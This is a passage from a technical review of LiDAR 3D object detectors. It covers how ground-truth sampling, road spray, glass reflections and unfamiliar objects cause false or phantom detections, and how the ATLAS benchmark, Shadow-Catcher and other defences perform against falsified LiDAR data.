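A common training technique may teach detectors to give even less weight to an object's surroundings. Yan, Mao and Li introduced it in *SECOND* in 2018 because a typical scene has too few labelled objects. Their network compared about 70,000 candidate boxes per KITTI point cloud with the labels, but each labelled object matched only four to six. Having so few matches slowed training and limited the final accuracy.

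To remedy this, they built a database of every labelled object in the training data, together with the points inside its box. During training, they added the points and labels of randomly chosen objects to the current scene, then deleted any pasted object that collided with another. This puts many more cars in each scene, and a car recorded on one street appears on many others. The method, called object database sampling or, in many papers, ground-truth sampling, soon became standard. Schinagl and colleagues used it for all the detectors they rescored, including CenterPoint.

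Pasting objects into training scenes is popular because it improves accuracy. In *Context-Aware Data Augmentation for LIDAR 3D Object Detection*, Hu, Duan and Ma (2022) found that it raised PointPillars' AP on KITTI for cars of moderate difficulty from 74.9 to 78.4. The effect is larger for rare classes. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues pasted trucks, buses and trailers into nuScenes scenes, which raised PointPillars' AP for these classes by 9.1 points on average. *Quantifying Data Augmentation for LiDAR based 3D Object Detection* (2020) describes the same technique as a way to balance foreground and background.

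But the collision test only checks whether two objects overlap. *Real3D-Aug* (2022) notes that the original method ignores visibility and occlusion. Pasted objects can therefore end up inside a wall or behind a building, as Hu, Duan and Ma show. Lee, Park and Kim (2022), in *Resolving Class Imbalance Problem for LiDAR-based Object Detector by Balanced Gradients*, found pedestrians pasted in the middle of roads meant for vehicles. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues show a trailer placed behind a wall that should hide it from the sensor.

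That trailer's surroundings show that the sensor could not have recorded it, but it is labelled "trailer" and the loss penalises a low score. The only features that reliably predict the label are those of the trailer's own shape. Over many such scenes, training therefore encourages the detector to rely on shape and give little weight to whether the object fits the place. Hu, Duan and Ma similarly argue that badly placed samples mislead a model about the relation between targets and backgrounds.

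If this is right, placing the objects more sensibly should help. Hu, Duan and Ma kept each pasted object at its original distance from the sensor, so that its point density stayed realistic, and rotated it around the sensor to where no obstacle would hide it. Compared with ordinary pasting, this raised SECOND's AP for moderately difficult cyclists from 64.1 to 69.8 and for pedestrians from 53.0 to 53.9, but lowered it for cars from 82.0 to 81.5. PointPillars also improved for pedestrians and cyclists and stayed level for cars. Hu, Duan and Ma suggest that pedestrians and cyclists benefit because their sparse, irregular points are hard to tell from noise when they appear in odd places.

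Lee and colleagues used a map of roads and pavements to remove pasted objects that were in the wrong place, such as pedestrians on a roadway. On KITTI, with lenient matching thresholds, this raised the AP of PV-RCNN, a two-stage detector, from 79.2 to 83.3 for cyclists but only from 94.4 to 94.7 for cars. In example scenes from nuScenes, their complete method produced fewer false positives than the baseline, which had predicted trucks in some implausible places. They attribute part of this reduction to changes they made to the detection heads, so the examples do not show how much placement contributed.

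Benchmarks do not consistently reward physical realism, however. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues compared three ways of pasting objects in a detector that also received their map of free space:

| Treatment of pasted objects | Bus AP | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| No pasted objects | 39.3 | 31.3 |
| Pasted without regard to visibility | 51.1 | 33.5 |
| Pasted, then removed where something would hide them | 41.6 | 32.9 |
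| Pasted, with the points that would hide them removed | 53.0 | 34.0 |

Removing the hidden objects made the scenes more consistent but lowered bus AP by nearly ten points compared with careless pasting, because few pasted buses remained. Cutting holes in the walls kept the buses and gave the best result. A developer who looks only at AP could reasonably choose careless pasting over removal, without learning from the benchmark whether the detector had become more likely to accept an object in an impossible place.

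None of these experiments measured how often detectors report phantoms or what scores they give them. The link between pasting and phantoms is plausible. Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) draw it in *ATLAS* from tests with falsified data, but their evidence is indirect. A direct test would be to train the same detector with and without pasted objects and compare the high-scoring boxes it produces in places known to be empty.

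### Training a separate outlier score

The ordinary score does not separate true from false boxes well enough, so Piroli and colleagues trained a second score to do this. Their method, LS-VOS, adds a small output, the uncertainty head, to PV-RCNN++. For each predicted box, the head takes the same internal features as the classifier and returns a number that should be high for outliers, which they define as boxes whose IoU with the labelled objects is below the benchmark's limit.

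The head needs examples of outliers to learn from. Some are the detector's own false positives on the training data, and LS-VOS makes the rest. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, first learns to reproduce the features of true positives. LS-VOS then compresses the features of a true positive, adds random noise to the compressed version, and reconstructs features from that. The noise in each compressed number is

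o = β(α + u),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1. With the standard settings of α = 0.25 and β = 1, the noise lies between 0.25 and 1.25. Small amounts produce outliers that closely resemble real objects and large amounts produce obvious ones, so the head learns from both. Without the minimum set by α, some artificial outliers would be almost identical to the features of real objects.

If f is the head's output and σ is the same function as in temperature scaling, the training loss is the average of −σ(f) over the outliers plus the average of −(1 − σ(f)) over the true positives. It is smallest when f is very high for every outlier and very low for every true positive. Unlike ordinary training on known classes, this loss penalises the network for scoring features just outside the familiar range like true positives, which pushes it towards a closed boundary.

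To test the result, Piroli and colleagues set a threshold that keeps 95% of the true positives and counted how many false positives also pass:

| Score used to filter boxes | False positives that pass, KITTI | False positives that pass, Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's own confidence | 32.3% | 40.1% |
| Normalizing flow | 41.4% | 38.4% |
| LS-VOS | 26.5% | 32.8% |

LS-VOS is clearly better than the detector's own score, but about a quarter of the false positives on KITTI and a third on Waymo still pass. Even using random noise as the artificial outlier features lowered that share on KITTI to 29.0%, more than half of the total improvement. Average precision hardly changed: the 3D average over the three KITTI classes was 71.6, compared with 71.2 for the unmodified detector.

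However, calibration on KITTI worsened, with the expected calibration error rising from 0.28 to 0.35. When the outlier loss had five times its standard weight, the share of false positives that passed fell to 20.6%, but the calibration error rose to 0.41. With a tenth of the standard weight, the figures were 30.7% and 0.29. Piroli and colleagues suspect that the tighter boundaries also lower the detector's confidence in real objects, and they suggest temperature scaling as a possible fix.

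### Unfamiliar objects and plausible phantoms

The normalizing flow, like the density-aware calibration described earlier, treats detections as likely false when their features are rare among true positives. On KITTI, it filtered out fewer false positives than the detector's ordinary score did. Piroli and colleagues plotted the features and found that a significant number of false positives lay close to true positives, which makes any method based on distance less effective.

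A detection can be unfamiliar without being false, and false without being unfamiliar:

| | Features resemble labelled objects | Features look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| An object is there | An ordinary car | A car of a rare shape, a stroller, a fallen branch |
| Nothing is there | A convincing phantom car | A shapeless cluster of stray points |

Methods that detect unfamiliar features distinguish the left column from the right, but they don't determine whether an object is there, which is the difference between the top and bottom rows and what a vehicle needs to establish.

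Much of the research on outliers in LiDAR data is about unknown real objects. These matter because detectors limited to known classes are vulnerable to unexpected objects, as Soum-Fontez, Deschaud and Goulette (2024) stress in *HD-OOD3D*. Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, distinguish their aim from that of LS-VOS, which is meant to find boxes where no object should be predicted. They look for real objects that CenterPoint has mistaken for one of its known classes.

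Kösel and colleagues assume that unknown objects produce different features from known ones. They make training examples by scaling real objects separately along each axis, by a factor of 0.1 to 0.5 or 1.5 to 3, and train a small network to tell these from normal objects. On nuScenes, with a threshold that keeps 95% of the known objects, 37% of the unknown objects still pass as known, compared with 63% for CenterPoint's own score and 86% for a normalizing flow, the worst result. Soum-Fontez and colleagues warn that results in this field depend heavily on how the evaluation is set up, so the exact figures warrant some caution.

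A network that learns to recognise odd proportions is unlikely to flag a phantom with the proportions of a car, so the method could correctly flag the stroller and still miss the phantom. This is an inference, because Kösel and colleagues only counted detections that matched a labelled object, which excludes phantoms.

Harmless real objects often have unfamiliar features too. When Kösel and colleagues set their threshold to keep 95% of known objects, their method flagged a mail delivery truck as unknown because it looked unlike other trucks. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), which labels individual points instead of boxes, shows two earlier methods marking ordinary tree trunks in a forest as anomalies. If a vehicle lowered its confidence in everything unfamiliar, it might ignore a delivery truck or a stroller while still braking for a car that does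 not exist. An unfamiliar object on the road is usually a reason for more caution, so low familiarity should not count as evidence that the road is clear.

The benefit that better training could bring depends on how similar the features of phantoms and real objects are. If they differ a little, a head like the one in LS-VOS might learn the difference from enough labelled phantoms. If they are identical, every score computed from those features alone must also be identical, whether it comes from the classifier, the uncertainty head or a density estimate. Only experiments can show how often phantoms come that close. The overlap that Piroli and colleagues observed suggests that this happens with false positives in general, but their false positives include misplaced boxes around real cars, whose features would resemble those of well-placed boxes.

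## What do spray, reflections and unfamiliar objects do to detections?

Spray from wet roads and reflections in glass can make a LiDAR detector report a vehicle or pedestrian where there is none, without anyone tampering with the sensor. Unfamiliar objects cause a different error, in which the detector mistakes a real object for something else. Researchers have measured how often these errors occur and how well remedies remove them. They have published much less about the detectors' confidence scores, so most results show that false detections are common but not that the detector was miscalibrated.

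### Road spray

Tyres on a wet road throw up droplets of water, which form a plume behind the vehicle. The droplets scatter laser light, and if enough of it returns, the sensor records a point in mid-air. They also weaken the light on its way to the vehicle and back, so the sensor records fewer points on the vehicle.

Spray needs only a wet road, as Walz, Bijelic and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Benchmark for Spray from Nearby Cutting Vehicles*. They estimate that North America and Europe have enough rain to cause spray about 100 times a year, compared with 12 times for dense fog. Natural spray is hard to repeat, so they fitted a car with a water tank, a pump and nozzles, then had it overtake a test vehicle and cut in front of it. The test vehicle carried two LiDARs on its roof, and the detector was PV-RCNN, trained on earlier recordings from the same vehicle. The spray left a trail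 of false points 13.5 metres long at 60 km/h and 22 metres long at 100 km/h.

With the 64-beam sensor, the detector found the spray car at every distance, but it also reported ghost objects in the plume. When the spray car overtook at 70 km/h, the ghost rate reached 100% while the car was 16 to 24 metres ahead. At 100 km/h, the rate reached 100% while the car was 20 to 32 metres ahead.

The 32-beam sensor led to far fewer false detections, but only because water blocked its view. The 64-beam sensor's whole housing spins and throws water off, while the 32-beam sensor's housing is fixed, so a film of water built up on it. In a stationary test with fine spray, the 32-beam sensor returned an average of 128 points, compared with 2,015 in clear conditions, and AP fell from 100 to 17.8.

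Spray also distorts the boxes around real cars. In the same stationary test, AP with the 64-beam sensor was 96.2 when a match required an IoU of 0.5, but 25 when it required 0.7. At the 0.7 threshold, many of the false positives were badly fitted boxes around real cars.

Walz and colleagues do not report the detector's scores, but the 100% ghost rate limits how high calibrated scores could have been. At those distances, the detector reported the spray car and at least one ghost each time, so at most half of these boxes were correct, and calibrated scores for them would average no more than 0.5. The published ghost rate does not show whether the detector was overconfident in spray, because its scores could have averaged 0.8, which would be overconfident, or 0.4, which would not.

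### Filtering points and checking with radar

*Towards Robust 3D Object Detection In Rainy Conditions* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2023), from the team that developed LS-VOS, tests two remedies that leave the detector unchanged. The first uses a network called AWNet to remove spray from the point cloud. AWNet gives each point an anomaly score, and the team set the threshold to keep 99% of valid points.

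The other remedy uses radar, which spray hardly affects. Walz and colleagues' radar detected the spray car throughout their tests. Piroli and colleagues enlarge the predicted boxes by a metre in every dimension and delete any that contain no radar target.

They tested both remedies on recordings of a car driving ahead on a wet surface at 50 to 130 km/h, using three detectors trained on nuScenes. The recordings also differ from nuScenes in other ways, such as where the sensor sits on the vehicle. To isolate the effect of spray, they made a second version of each detector, fine-tuned on nuScenes data and 112 spray-free scans from the new recordings. The table gives AP over all distances:

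| Detector | No remedy | Point filter | Radar check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointPillars | 57.2 | 68.5 | 60.5 | 67.5 |
| SECOND | 92.4 | 93.6 | 94.6 | 94.7 |
| CenterPoint | 41.7 | 46.2 | 89.8 | 90.0 |
| PointPillars, fine-tuned | 86.0 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 88.9 |
| SECOND, fine-tuned | 93.6 | 94.8 | 95.2 | 95.1 |
| CenterPoint, fine-tuned | 86.8 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 92.9 |

The radar check raised CenterPoint's AP from 41.7 to 89.8, but fine-tuning on spray-free scans, without any remedy, raised it from 41.7 to 86.8. Most of CenterPoint's errors therefore came from the unfamiliar setting, not the water. The fine-tuned detectors are a better test of the remedies against spray. Together, the remedies raised AP by 6.1 points for CenterPoint, 2.9 for PointPillars and 1.5 for SECOND.

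These recordings were an easy test for the radar check. The site was empty except for one other vehicle, so a box without a radar target was almost certainly false. In dense traffic, an enlarged box around a ghost could include the radar target of a neighbouring car. But the enlargement is necessary, because radar usually registers the back of the car ahead, which can lie just outside an inaccurate box. Without the enlargement, the radar check lowered the fine-tuned detectors' average AP from 88.8 to 87.7.

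Filtering out points can also make detection worse. DSOR, a filter designed for falling snow, lowered the same average to 79.7. AWNet raised it to 91.2. With a threshold that kept 95% of valid points, AWNet raised it only to 90.2, because it then also removed some of the car's points. Piroli and colleagues trained AWNet on data from the same collection of spray recordings, so it may perform worse on other roads and sensors.

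The 2023 test used labels generated by another detector. Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues (2024), in *SemanticSpray++*, labelled 36 of the scenes with 3D boxes and included a van as well as a car. Fine-tuning on spray-free scans again helped greatly, raising CenterPoint's AP from 30.7 to 88.8 for the car and from 13.1 to 71.0 for the van. In the example scenes, detectors without fine-tuning reported false objects in both the spray and the surroundings. After fine-tuning, they reported false objects only in the spray.

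Piroli and colleagues also tested a network that assigns a class to every point. Trained on nuScenes, it most often labelled spray points as man-made structures or trucks, which they interpret as a sign of overconfidence. Their data are not enough to show this, because they include the chosen classes but not the scores, and the network has to choose a class for every point even if all its scores are low.

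Neither study reports scores or calibration for the box detectors, but the radar check would affect calibration even without changing any scores. Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes in spray a score of 0.9 and 60 are correct. If the check deletes 30 of the 40 false boxes and no correct ones, 60 of the remaining 70 are correct, or 86%, which is close to the score of 0.9. If the boxes had scored 0.6, they would have been calibrated before the check and underconfident after it. A developer who uses such a check should therefore fit any recalibration to the boxes that pass it.

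### Reflections from glass

A window reflects part of a laser pulse and lets the rest through. Suppose the window is 5 metres from the sensor, and the reflected light travels another 4 metres to a pedestrian on the sensor's side of the glass. If the light returns the same way, it travels 18 metres in total, and the sensor computes a range of 9 metres. The sensor cannot detect that the path was bent, so it places the point 9 metres away along the original beam direction, 4 metres behind the glass.

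Many beams reflected this way produce a mirror image with the size and shape of the pedestrian. Because the points of this naturally occurring phantom resemble those of a real object, a detector that relies mainly on shape is unlikely to give it a low score.

*Ghost-FWL* (Ikeda, Hara and colleagues, 2026) explains that mirror images of real objects have become a bigger problem as more sensitive sensors pick up weaker reflections. Earlier methods identify a mirror image by comparing it with the original object, which may be out of view because automotive LiDARs often cover only 80 to 120 degrees.

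Ikeda and colleagues instead use information that ordinary LiDARs discard. A standard sensor finds the main peaks in the returning light and outputs only the corresponding points. A full-waveform LiDAR records the light's brightness over time, including the height and width of each peak. Their sensor records 512 by 400 directions, each in up to 700 time steps of about a nanosecond, with each step equivalent to 15 centimetres of range.

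The dataset has 24,412 labelled frames from ten indoor and outdoor scenes with glass. The peaks were labelled using a detailed 3D map of each scene, with the ghosts removed and the glass marked. A peak near a mapped surface counts as an object, and a peak behind the glass that matches no mapped surface counts as a ghost. The 7.5 billion labelled peaks also include noise and reflections from the glass itself.

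Their method has three steps:

- A network learns from unlabelled recordings to reconstruct hidden parts of the waveform data, along with the position, height and width of the peaks.
- A small classifier then uses what this network has learned to label each peak as object, glass, ghost or noise.
- The system deletes the points that come from ghost peaks and passes the rest to the detector.

In scenes that the network had not seen in training, this removed 91.8% of the ghost points.

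To test the effect on detection, Ikeda and colleagues recorded 102 frames of pedestrians near glass in four scenes, three of them indoors. They ran PV-RCNN, trained on KITTI, and measured the share of ghost reflections that it reported as pedestrians. The share was 67.9% with standard processing that keeps the three strongest peaks in each direction, and 75.8% with processing that keeps the two strongest. After ghost removal, it fell to 1.34%.

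A fall of this size is unlikely to be due to the small sample. The 67.9% figure is less informative about cars in traffic, because PV-RCNN was trained on data from a different sensor on the streets of Karlsruhe, while the test used a custom sensor, mostly indoors. A detector trained on data from the same sensor might report more or fewer of the ghosts as objects. Both standard settings also keep secondary peaks, where ghosts are likely to appear, and the test did not include a setting that keeps only the strongest peak.

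The detection test measured only the ghosts, so it does not show whether the filter also made the detector miss real pedestrians. The method is also currently too slow for driving, because it processes 2.35 full frames a second, while LiDARs usually deliver 10 to 20.

Ikeda and colleagues report neither the scores of the ghost pedestrians nor the detector's calibration, so the ghosts in the 67.9% may have scored anywhere from just above the detector's threshold to close to 1. Their result matters because the waveform may differ even where a mirror image and a real pedestrian produce the same points. A vehicle could then use the waveform to reject a ghost that the detector could not.

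### Unfamiliar objects

A PointPillars detector trained on KITTI reported a bicycle rack as a pedestrian with a score of 0.86 and a signboard as a pedestrian with a score of 0.74 (Huang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*). These errors are false positives but not phantoms, because the detector misclassified real objects.

Examples like these are rare in ordinary test data, so Huang and colleagues inserted unfamiliar objects into KITTI scenes. Some came from a driving simulator, some were objects that the KITTI benchmark ignores, and some were unusual vehicles from the Waymo data, such as diggers. Others were roadside objects in KITTI that the detector had mistaken for pedestrians, including bicycle racks, signs and potted plants.

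They then tested methods that give each detection an outlier score. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object gets a higher outlier score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. One method simply treats a low class score as a sign of an unfamiliar object, while a normalizing flow estimates how common the object's features are among familiar objects:

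| Unfamiliar objects | AUROC, class score | AUROC, normalizing flow |
|---|---|---|
| From the simulator | 96.0% | 93.6% |
| Ignored by the KITTI benchmark | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| KITTI roadside objects mistaken for pedestrians | 82.8% | 91.7% |
| Unusual Waymo vehicles | 83.2% | 85.4% |
| All | 90.0% | 90.3% |

Neither method is best for every kind of object. The class score works very well on simulated objects but worst on the real roadside objects that had already fooled the detector, so testing only on simulated objects would make the score look more reliable than it is.

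Huang and colleagues plot the distribution of class scores for each group, but these plots do not show how often an unfamiliar object gets a high score, because they kept an inserted object only if the detector scored it above 0.3. If 950 of 1,000 unfamiliar objects scored 0.3 or less, the test would contain only the other 50. The study does not measure calibration error, and AUROC cannot replace that measurement because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores.

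The inserted objects also cast no "shadow", the gap that a real object leaves in the points behind it. Huang and colleagues considered this acceptable because their detector had seen similar insertions in training, which used the common technique of pasting objects into scenes. Kösel and colleagues object that a missing shadow or unusual brightness could reveal that an object was inserted, so results may not carry over to real traffic.

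Their alternative uses real objects in their original places. They treat nine rare nuScenes classes, such as strollers, animals and debris, as unfamiliar and remove every training scene that contains one. This reduced the training data by about 35% but lowered CenterPoint's mean AP only from 55.6 to 54.1. The validation data contain 4,513 unfamiliar objects, but 3,332 of them belong to a single class for objects that people push or pull, so variety is limited.

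In this test, the normalizing flow went from the best method to the worst, with an AUROC of 67.0% and large differences between training runs. CenterPoint's own score reached 85.1%, and the network that Kösel and colleagues trained on rescaled objects reached 89.0%. The two studies differ in detector, dataset and type of unfamiliar object, so it is unclear which of these caused the change. A good result for an outlier method on one benchmark is evidently weak evidence that it will do well on another.

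Rescaling CenterPoint's raw outputs so that its class scores add up to 1, which they normally need not do, worked almost as well as the trained network. The rescaling lowers the top score when an object scores fairly high for several classes. It raised AUROC to 88.9%. With a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar objects, 45% of unfamiliar ones still pass, compared with 37% for the trained network.

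Even the trained network would raise many false alarms. About 2.2% of the labelled objects in the validation data are unfamiliar. If the same share holds for detections, 10,000 detections would include about 216 unfamiliar objects and 9,784 familiar ones. The threshold would flag about 136 of the unfamiliar objects (63%) and 489 of the familiar ones (5%), so only about 22% of the flagged detections would be unfamiliar.

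### How the evaluation changes the result

Kösel and colleagues count a detection only if its centre lies within half a metre of a labelled object. Soum-Fontez and colleagues tested how the results change with this maximum distance and with the minimum CenterPoint score. They used Argoverse 2, a driving dataset with denser point clouds than nuScenes, and treated its 11 rarest classes as unfamiliar. Their method, HD-OOD3D, adds to CenterPoint a small network that judges whether each detection is unfamiliar. They trained it with labelled examples of the unfamiliar classes.

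| Minimum score | Maximum distance | Unfamiliar objects included | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tested | 2 m | 38.9% | 84.9% |
| 0.3 | 2 m | 26.2% | 88.6% |
| 0.5 | 2 m | 11.7% | 91.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 m | 7.6% | 93.6% |

Stricter settings improve the results because they exclude more of the unfamiliar objects from the evaluation. The strictest settings exclude more than 92% of them. Soum-Fontez and colleagues chose a minimum score of 0.3 and a distance of 2 metres as a compromise, and they recommend that researchers always report these settings.

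Results often differ less between methods than between settings. In a comparison by Soum-Fontez and colleagues, the approach of Kösel and colleagues reached an AUROC of 88.6%, while HD-OOD3D reached 86.8% in one table and 88.6% in another. Soum-Fontez and colleagues still prefer HD-OOD3D because it scored 99.7% on a measure of precision for familiar objects, compared with 70.5% for the other approach.

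Developers will not have labels for every unfamiliar object, so Soum-Fontez and colleagues tried a substitute. From each scan, they took CenterPoint's five most confident detections that overlapped no labelled object and used them as training examples of unfamiliar objects. This gave an AUROC of 81.9%, better than the 77.2% from rescaled familiar objects but below the result with true labels.

This automatic labelling could be risky where phantoms are common. A confident detection without a label may be a real object that nobody labelled, or it may be a phantom in spray or behind glass. Training the network on both as "unfamiliar" would make it flag them in the same way, although a vehicle should avoid a real object and can drive through spray. The published tests can't show whether this happens, because they exclude detections that are not near a labelled object. Like Kösel and colleagues,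 Soum-Fontez and colleagues measure how well scores separate groups of objects and do not report calibration error.

### Scores of wrong detections in rain

The spray and glass studies don't show whether a detector scores its false detections lower in worse conditions. If it did, a fixed confidence threshold would still remove many of them. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* provides some evidence on this for rain, but not for ghosts specifically.

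The paper combines four PointPillars networks and keeps a car detection only if at least three of them detect the car. It measures uncertainty as 1 minus the networks' average confidence, using a confidence of 0 for any network that outputs no box. On daytime nuScenes scenes, 33% of detections were wrong in clear weather and 42% in rain. Median uncertainty differed by at most 0.03 between the two conditions, for both correct and wrong detections, so the additional errors did not come with noticeably lower confidence.

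Of the detections accepted by a threshold chosen in clear weather, 12% were wrong in clear weather and 17% in rain. The rise is about what one would expect if the scores stayed the same and only the errors became more common. Before the threshold was applied, there were 0.33/0.67, or 0.49, wrong detections for every correct one in clear weather and 0.42/0.58, or 0.72, in rain, which is about 1.5 times as many. If the threshold accepts the same proportions of correct and wrong detections as before, the ratio among accepted detections also rises by a factor of 1.5, from 0.12/0.88, or 0.14, to 0.20, which makes 17% of them wrong.

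At the same confidence, these detections were therefore less likely to be correct in rain than in clear weather. AUROC, which here measures how well the uncertainty separates wrong detections from correct ones, did not reflect this difference. It was 84.4% in clear weather and 85.6% in rain.

The result does not isolate the effect of rain, because the rainy scenes also differ from the clear ones in location and traffic. Only 24 scenes were rainy, too few to show whether the threshold still meets its limit in rain when each recording counts as one independent observation. The "rain" label also covers scenes with a wet road but no falling rain. The wrong detections include badly placed boxes, duplicates and objects of other classes as well as empty boxes, so the scores of false detections caused by spray could behave differently.

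## What have tests with falsified LiDAR data shown?

Researchers have shown that an outsider can falsify a vehicle's LiDAR measurements to add a nonexistent object or hide a real one. Unlike the spray and glass studies, tests with falsified data provide the scores that detectors give to phantoms.

### What ATLAS found

In June 2026, Zhang and colleagues released ATLAS, a benchmark of more than 460,000 point clouds based on 195 drives from the Waymo data. They used simulation to add phantom vehicles in some tests and to remove points from real vehicles in others. They ran nine detectors on the resulting point clouds, including CenterPoint, newer designs that use up to 32 sweeps, and one that combines LiDAR with camera images.

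The detectors that do best on ordinary data were better at finding vehicles with missing points, but they were also more likely to report phantoms. The table shows four of the nine, with results averaged over all the tests of each kind:

| Detector | Mean AP, ordinary data | Phantom vehicles reported | Real vehicles missed after point removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one sweep | 65.7 | 19% | 89% |
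| CenterPoint, four sweeps | 69.1 | 27% | 76% |
| MSF, eight sweeps | 74.4 | 35% | 74% |
| PTT, 32 sweeps | 74.9 | 32% | 71% |

The nine detectors ranked in nearly opposite order for resistance to phantoms and resistance to removal (R² = 0.87). The two versions of CenterPoint are the most useful to compare because they share a design. Three extra sweeps raised mean AP and helped the detector find real vehicles, but also led it to report nearly one and a half times as many phantoms.

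Mean AP barely reflected the false detections. On the tests with phantoms, single-sweep CenterPoint's mean AP averaged 65.3, which was 0.4 points below its usual level. PTT's stayed at 74.9, even though PTT reported almost a third of the phantoms.

Many of the detected phantoms also got high confidence scores. Zhang and colleagues write that, for most detectors and tests, at least 20% of phantom detections scored above 0.7, though they give 25% in one figure caption. Both percentages cover only the phantoms that a detector reported. If a detector reported a quarter of all phantoms and a fifth of those scored above 0.7, one in twenty of all phantoms would be detected with a score above 0.7.

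A higher confidence threshold would not solve the problem. In most tests, less than 20% of the detectors' correct detections of real vehicles after point removal scored above 0.7. A threshold of 0.7 could therefore discard a larger share of these real vehicles than of the phantoms.

Zhang and colleagues published the scores of the affected objects, not the precision of all boxes at each score, so their results don't measure calibration. They counted a phantom as reported only if a predicted box overlapped its intended position with an IoU of at least 0.7. A box on the empty road with less overlap would not count, though a vehicle might still brake for it. Under the same rule, a real vehicle counts as missed if the detector finds it but fits the box badly. The falsified data are simulated, so Zhang and colleagues still want to confirm their rankings with physical tests.

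### Why better detectors accept more phantoms

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weakness to object database sampling, which pastes recorded objects into training scenes and so rewards detectors for accepting inserted objects. They also found that detectors with a memory of earlier sweeps relied mostly on the current one, and that their confidence in a false object faded quickly once the data were clean again.

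To separate the two explanations, the team built Latent Occupancy Tracking (LOT), a small memory module that predicts which areas should be occupied and filters out data that do not fit before the detector proposes any boxes. They added it to PHiM, a detector that processes each sweep in sections, and trained versions with and without LOT on 5% of the Waymo data. With LOT, the detector missed an average of 92% of vehicles after point removal, down from 94%, but it reported 22% of phantoms, up from 20%.

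LOT therefore helped only a little against removal and did not help against phantoms. Zhang and colleagues take the phantom result as support for the sampling explanation, since LOT worked within a single sweep and had no earlier errors to carry forward. However, LOT also raised PHiM's mean AP on ordinary data from 49.0 to 54.3, and more accurate detectors generally accept more phantoms. The phantom result may be another instance of that pattern, in which case it does not identify the cause.

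### Looking for a shadow

If detectors cannot reliably reject phantoms, a separate check is needed. LiDAR sensors already have some protection, because manufacturers vary and mark the laser pulses to prevent interference between LiDARs. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) cites earlier tests in which none of these features was enough to prevent serious failures, such as missed pedestrians. The paper proposes reconstructing the scene from the full waveform of the returning light, the same kind of data that Ikeda and colleagues used to remove reflections.

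Other defences work with ordinary point clouds and test whether an object obeys the laws of physics. A solid object blocks the laser, so it should cast a shadow, a region behind it with no returns. In *Shadow-Catcher*, Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) examined 607 labelled objects in 120 KITTI scenes and found shadows for 597 (98.3%). Most of the other ten were directly in front of something else, as when a person stood in front of a parked vehicle, so the shadow could not be assigned to one object.

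Shadow-Catcher takes each box from the detector and calculates where its shadow should be. Lines from the sensor past the edges of the box give the sides of the shadow. Its length follows from similar triangles:

l = d · h / (H − h),

where d is the distance to the far end of the object, h is the object's height and H is the height of the sensor. For a car 1.5 metres high whose far end is 8 metres away, a sensor 2 metres above the road gives a shadow of 8 × 1.5/0.5, or 24 metres.

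The program then looks for points in this region, up to 20 centimetres above the ground. Real shadows can contain some points because boxes are inexact and sensors are noisy. The program therefore gives more weight to points in the middle of the shadow or close to the object than to points near the edges. If the weighted score is too high, Shadow-Catcher flags the object as suspicious. A second classifier then labels the object as either a phantom or a real object with false points behind it, and is correct about 96% of the time.

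In tests with falsified cars, pedestrians and cyclists, the shadow check flagged 94% of the phantoms. It also flagged 6.9% of the real objects, typically because points from a larger object behind them fell in their shadow. It missed phantoms mostly because of gaps in the sensor's measurements. Checking one object took between 3 and 21 milliseconds on average.

The shadow check wrongly flags 6.9% of real objects, which is a high error rate for a check that runs on every object. In a scene with 20 real vehicles, it would flag one or two per sweep on average, and a vehicle that deleted every flagged box would regularly ignore real traffic. A failed check should not count as proof that an object is absent, so it makes more sense to use the result to adjust the detector's score. Suppose a box has a calibrated score of 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1 that an object is there. Real objects fail the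 check 6.9% of the time and phantoms fail it 94% of the time, so a failure multiplies the odds by 0.069/0.94, or about 0.073. The odds fall to 0.66 to 1, and the probability to about 40%. If the box passes, the probability rises to about 99%. This calculation assumes that every false box is a phantom like those in the test and that the check's errors do not depend on the score.

Later tests suggest that Shadow-Catcher can impair the detection of real objects more than earlier tests showed. Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Exorcising "Wraith"*, added it to PointPillars with the threshold that Hau and colleagues recommend. On unfalsified KITTI data, AP for cars fell from 72.3 to 50.6. This may be because PointPillars' boxes fit less well than the human-drawn boxes on which Hau and colleagues tested their check, which put the expected shadow in the wrong place. With looser thresholds, AP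 fell much less.

### Checking the parts of an object

Xiao and colleagues check detections with a trained neural network instead of a fixed rule. They divide each detected car into small vertical columns, and the network classifies each column as part of a real object or not, based on the points in it and their distance from the sensor. If too few columns are classified as real, the program deletes the detection. In most of their tests, this removed at least 70% of the false cars, compared with less than 30% for the best earlier method.

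The learned check did not reduce accuracy on ordinary data. Precision for cars rose by 3 to 7 percentage points across three detectors, so the check evidently also removes some everyday false positives. But its confidence is lower for distant vehicles, and it relies on false objects differing from real ones in their details, so closer copies would be harder to detect.

Xiao and colleagues also tested the check with a simulated vehicle in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. The vehicle braked hard for a phantom in 2 of 15 runs without the check and in none of 15 with it. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the check helps, because even if the braking rate had stayed at 2 in 15, there would be a 12% chance of seeing no hard braking in 15 runs.

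A phantom made by a reflection is harder to catch because each of its points is a genuine measurement of a real surface, placed in the wrong position. *MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, 2026) checks for three signs of a mirror image: all the points lie in directions that pass through the mirror, they appear behind it even though it is opaque, and the returning light is dimmer because it was reflected twice. The program confirms a suspected phantom over several sweeps, then deletes its points before they reach the detector.

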